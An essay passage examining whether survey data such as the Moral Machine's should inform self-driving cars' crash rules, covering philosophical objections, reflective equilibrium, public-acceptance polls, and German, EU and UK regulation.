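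These replies refute Harris's claim that the surveys are useless. The comparison with the flat earth also fails in one respect. A poll about the shape of the earth is worthless because we can measure the earth, but nobody can measure the right crash rule, and philosophers test their own theories partly against intuitions about cases. The replies support asking the public in general, but they do not show that answers to a forced choice about strangers are the kind of public opinion that deserves weight.

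Paulo and colleagues' legal argument is less convincing. They distinguish an emergency, in which a person must act at once, from the regulation of situations that will recur. German lawyers illustrate the emergency with an ancient example in which a drowning sailor pushes another off a plank that can carry only one of them. The act is unlawful, but German law excuses it because demanding that people sacrifice themselves would be too much. On a conservative reading, only someone whose own life is in danger can use this excuse, so a programmer could not.

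Paulo and colleagues object that when a state refuses for this reason to choose between two people, it lets both die to keep the law "blameless". They suggest that a state's duty to protect life may oblige it to choose. Their argument is persuasive when staying on course would kill everyone at risk, as in the earlier example of the mother and child. In the usual survey dilemma, however, staying on course kills only one of the two groups, so refusing to choose leads to more deaths only if the group in the car's path is larger.

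In *Programming Away Human Rights and Responsibilities?* (2020), Mrinalini Kochupillai, Christoph Lütge and Franziska Poszler praised the Moral Machine's data as philosophically useful, but argued that turning the findings into principles for machines would violate human rights law and human dignity. They drew on tort law, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the German ethics code.

The argument is strong because rights protect people from majorities as well as from officials. If 90% of voters wanted cars to hit homeless people rather than executives, their votes could not waive a homeless person's right to equal protection. The argument is much weaker against asking whether a car should stay on course or choose at random, since neither rule ranks people, and it hardly applies to asking how much room to leave a cyclist. It is therefore an objection to acting on certain answers,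 not to asking the public about risk.

A response to the Moral Machine in The Conversation raises a different objection, that surveys cannot show why people hold their preferences. A driver who had hit someone could not justify it by saying that most people would have done the same. The article argues that democratic decisions require participation, debate and citizens who justify their choices to one another. Workshops come closer to this ideal than a website does, but only a few people can attend them. Researchers could then use a representative survey to check whether everyone else accepts the participants' reasons.

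### Filtering preferences

Savulescu and colleagues argue that policymakers can neither adopt public preferences directly nor ignore them. Even a rule as simple as "use the three strongest preferences" requires policymakers to decide whose preferences to rank, because the relative strength of preferences varies across the Moral Machine's clusters. In the Eastern cluster, the preference for the young was weaker than the preference for people who cross legally, and in the Southern cluster, the preference for people of high status was nearly as strong as the one for the young.

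Some preferences should be ignored no matter how strong they are, such as a wish to save members of one's own ethnic group. The Moral Machine's designers left race and nationality out of the dilemmas but included gender, fitness and social status, so they had filtered the public's preferences before anyone responded.

Leaving the decision to moral theory also has problems, because the theories disagree. In the standard trolley problem, utilitarians would divert the trolley, some philosophers who believe in strict moral duties would not, and a strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin to give all six people the same chance. Policymakers could therefore appoint whichever expert agrees with them. The theories also rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, so Savulescu and colleagues warn of replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". They also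 reject letting owners program their own cars, because most owners would protect themselves and their families.

Their alternative adapts reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls in which a person revises both general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. In the collective version, surveys supply the public's judgments, and deliberation is used to look for coherence among those judgments, people's behaviour and competing ethical principles. Public attitudes should carry much more weight where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists largely agree.

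Applied to the Moral Machine's results, this procedure would probably discard the preference for people of higher status, because few moral theories support it and respondents favored it less when they could choose equality. The procedure would be more likely to keep the preference for saving more lives. Paulo and colleagues report that when Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as a third option, 60% of participants still wanted cars to save more people, and 81.6% did when the wording made clear that somebody would die. Many moral theories also support saving more lives, though some limit how a car may do it.

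Age is the hard case. One side can argue that an elderly person has already had most of a lifetime, and the other that everyone's life has equal standing. The procedure is supposed to give public attitudes the most weight in reasonable disagreements like this one, but the survey results are least reliable here. The share of participants who chose impartiality about age ranged from 41% to 77%, depending on the study and its wording.

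Another worry is that the filter makes the moral decision and the survey adds nothing. If most visitors had saved cats rather than people, no government would have programmed cars accordingly, so the survey isn't what justifies putting people first. But a survey could make a difference when the choice is between two impartial rules. If a representative sample preferred random choice to staying on course, a government could reasonably adopt random choice.

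Whether survey results about age can influence how vehicles behave depends on how the filter is written. If it excludes all personal characteristics, the results can't matter. If it excludes only those that nobody could justify using to the people who lose out, the results might matter, but someone must decide what counts as a justification, and that decision may affect more people than the survey does.

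Paulo and colleagues would disregard a majority vote that turns against a specifiable minority, such as when a population that is 70% elderly votes to save the elderly. This test is sensible for ethnicity but harder to apply to age, because any rule that favours one age group has identifiable losers, whether or not the majority meant to harm them. If the same population voted to save the young, the rule would also disadvantage a specifiable group, the elderly, but they would have chosen that burden themselves.

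Legislators and constitutional courts are the obvious choice to filter survey answers, since they already set limits on what majorities may do. They could publish their criteria before commissioning a survey. Otherwise they may be tempted to find bias only in the answers they dislike.

People who want the public to decide directly might prefer a referendum. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compared referendums with collective reflective equilibrium, using the question of whether patients' responsibility for their own health should affect their care. They concluded that referendums often give coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences. The same criticism applies to surveys that ask people to choose between two pictures.

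### Would people reject the cars?

The acceptance argument is attractive because it needs little moral agreement. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year under a popular crash rule, and a better but unpopular rule would save another five people if everyone kept using the cars. If more than about 0.5% of users gave up the cars because of the unpopular rule, more people would die than under the popular one. The safety benefits could be large. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation document, cites research by Waymo in which the company's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had.

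However, the argument can favour a rule that people consider wrong. In the 2015 studies of the social dilemma, participants approved of cars that minimise casualties but were more willing to buy cars that protect their passengers. A government that cared only about sales would allow the second kind, at the expense of pedestrians, who are not customers. If enough buyers were racist, the same reasoning would support a racist crash rule. Acceptance can therefore be one reason to choose between permissible rules, but it can't show that a rule is permissible.

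The argument also assumes that crash rules affect whether people accept the cars, and recent polls give only limited support for this. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that the British fear job losses most, but a different crash rule would not prevent them.

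GB News' *Motorists back away from self-driving cars* reports a British survey that asked opponents of self-driving cars about their main concern. Nearly a quarter named safety and the risk of accidents, 18% technical failure, 17% the lack of human control, 12% hacking, 11% insurance and liability, 10% ethical dilemmas in emergencies, and 8% cost. The figures add up to about 100%, so each person could apparently give only one answer. Ethical dilemmas were thus the main concern for a small minority of opponents.

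These polls do not show that crash rules are unimportant. People worried about safety may be wondering whether the car would protect them or a pedestrian, and people who object to the lack of human control may dislike the idea of a machine choosing who dies. Someone who mainly fears software failure may still care about dilemmas. A poll taken before a widely reported case of a car choosing its victim cannot measure the anger such a case would cause.

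Some people may oppose driverless cars no matter what crash rule the cars follow. In another YouGov poll, 59% of 1,000 British adults said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances, and 85% would choose a human driver if the price and convenience were the same. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 71% of U.S. adults would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car.

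Such attitudes may soften with experience. Gallup found that Americans who had ridden in a driverless car were more likely to see such cars as safer and to say they would own or lease one, although early riders were probably more enthusiastic to begin with. Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026) reports that many people in Britain had not formed a view on some of the wider questions the technology raises.

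To test the acceptance argument properly, researchers would have to vary the crash rule and see whether acceptance changes. They could ask people to choose between taxi services that differ in price, safety record, effect on drivers' jobs and published crash rule. If the crash rule hardly affected their choices, the argument would be much weaker for passengers. Researchers could then show another group a news report of a fatal crash under each rule and ask whether the service should keep its licence. That would come closer to measuring the backlash Awad and colleagues had in mind, and would include people who never ride in the taxis.

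### What authorities have decided

In June 2017, before the Moral Machine's results appeared, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 ethical rules for self-driving vehicles. Under rule 7, if an accident is unavoidable, protecting human life takes priority over protecting animals and property. Rule 9 forbids cars to distinguish between possible victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

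Rule 7 agrees with the strongest preference found in the Moral Machine study, for sparing humans over pets, but rule 9 contradicts the preference for sparing the young. The commission left some room for what the public wanted on the number of lives. Bonnefon, a co-author of the study, saw nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but thought it unfortunate that German citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, especially when the specialists disagreed.

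The commission's rules were only advice, but a law that took effect in July 2021 made some of them binding. A driverless vehicle must have a system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If danger to human lives is unavoidable, the system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The Moral Machine study was available by then, but legislators kept the ban on considering age. Paulo and colleagues still call the German regulation of moral dilemmas ambiguous. The law rules out some grounds for a decision without specifying what the car should do instead, and several impartial rules would satisfy it.

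The clearest link to survey research at the European level is Bonnefon, who chaired the expert group that wrote *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) for the European Commission. The group advised that a car's behaviour in a dilemma can be ethical if it results from continuously distributing risk to improve road safety and reduce inequality between different kinds of road user. It did not recommend programming cars with weights from the Moral Machine or any other survey. Its approach to risk is close to the idea of a statistical trolley problem, so the researchers' thinking probably influenced the advice more than their respondents' answers did.

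The expert report is not binding, but a 2022 EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles is. It bans weighing lives by personal characteristics, as German law does. It also forbids giving people outside the vehicle less protection than those inside. A manufacturer in the EU is therefore not allowed to sell the passenger-first car that participants in the 2015 studies were more willing to buy.

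The regulation also requires vehicles to be free of unreasonable risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that a risk is unreasonable under the regulation if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. If "overall" means the total, a fleet could comply while shifting some risk from passengers to pedestrians. Nolte and colleagues add that developers must balance safety against mobility, since a car that drives too cautiously is of little use. The public could usefully advise on how far to shift risk and how much delay to accept for safety.

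The United Kingdom has consulted the public far more, but mainly about how safe the vehicles should be. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers will use the principles when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. The authorisation scheme is not yet operating. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the draft has ten principles, that consultation on it was due to close on 9 September 2026, and that the Act is expected to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027.

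Public input did influence the draft. The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three locations. Participants described careful and competent driving in terms of behaviours such as anticipating hazards, and tended not to mention statistics or outcomes. Most respondents to a call for evidence in 2025 did the same. The department cited both when it based the draft principles on behaviours that examiners can test, such as vehicle control, obeying traffic rules and interacting with other road users.

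The department gave less weight to public opinion on how strict the standard should be. A report by the consultancy DG Cities found that requiring cars to be safer than a careful and competent driver could significantly increase public support, but the department proposed a standard equivalent to such a driver. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, that a higher standard might go beyond a planned UN regulation, and that it would probably delay the vehicles and their expected safety benefits. This reverses the acceptance argument, because the department chose the less popular standard to get the cars on the road sooner.

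The Act also requires the transport secretary to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year, which gives Britain a regular chance to revisit such choices. Paulo and colleagues expect public standards to change as people forget how many crashes human drivers used to cause and pay more attention to those that remain. They suggest that programming acceptable to the public in 2023 might be unacceptable by 2033.
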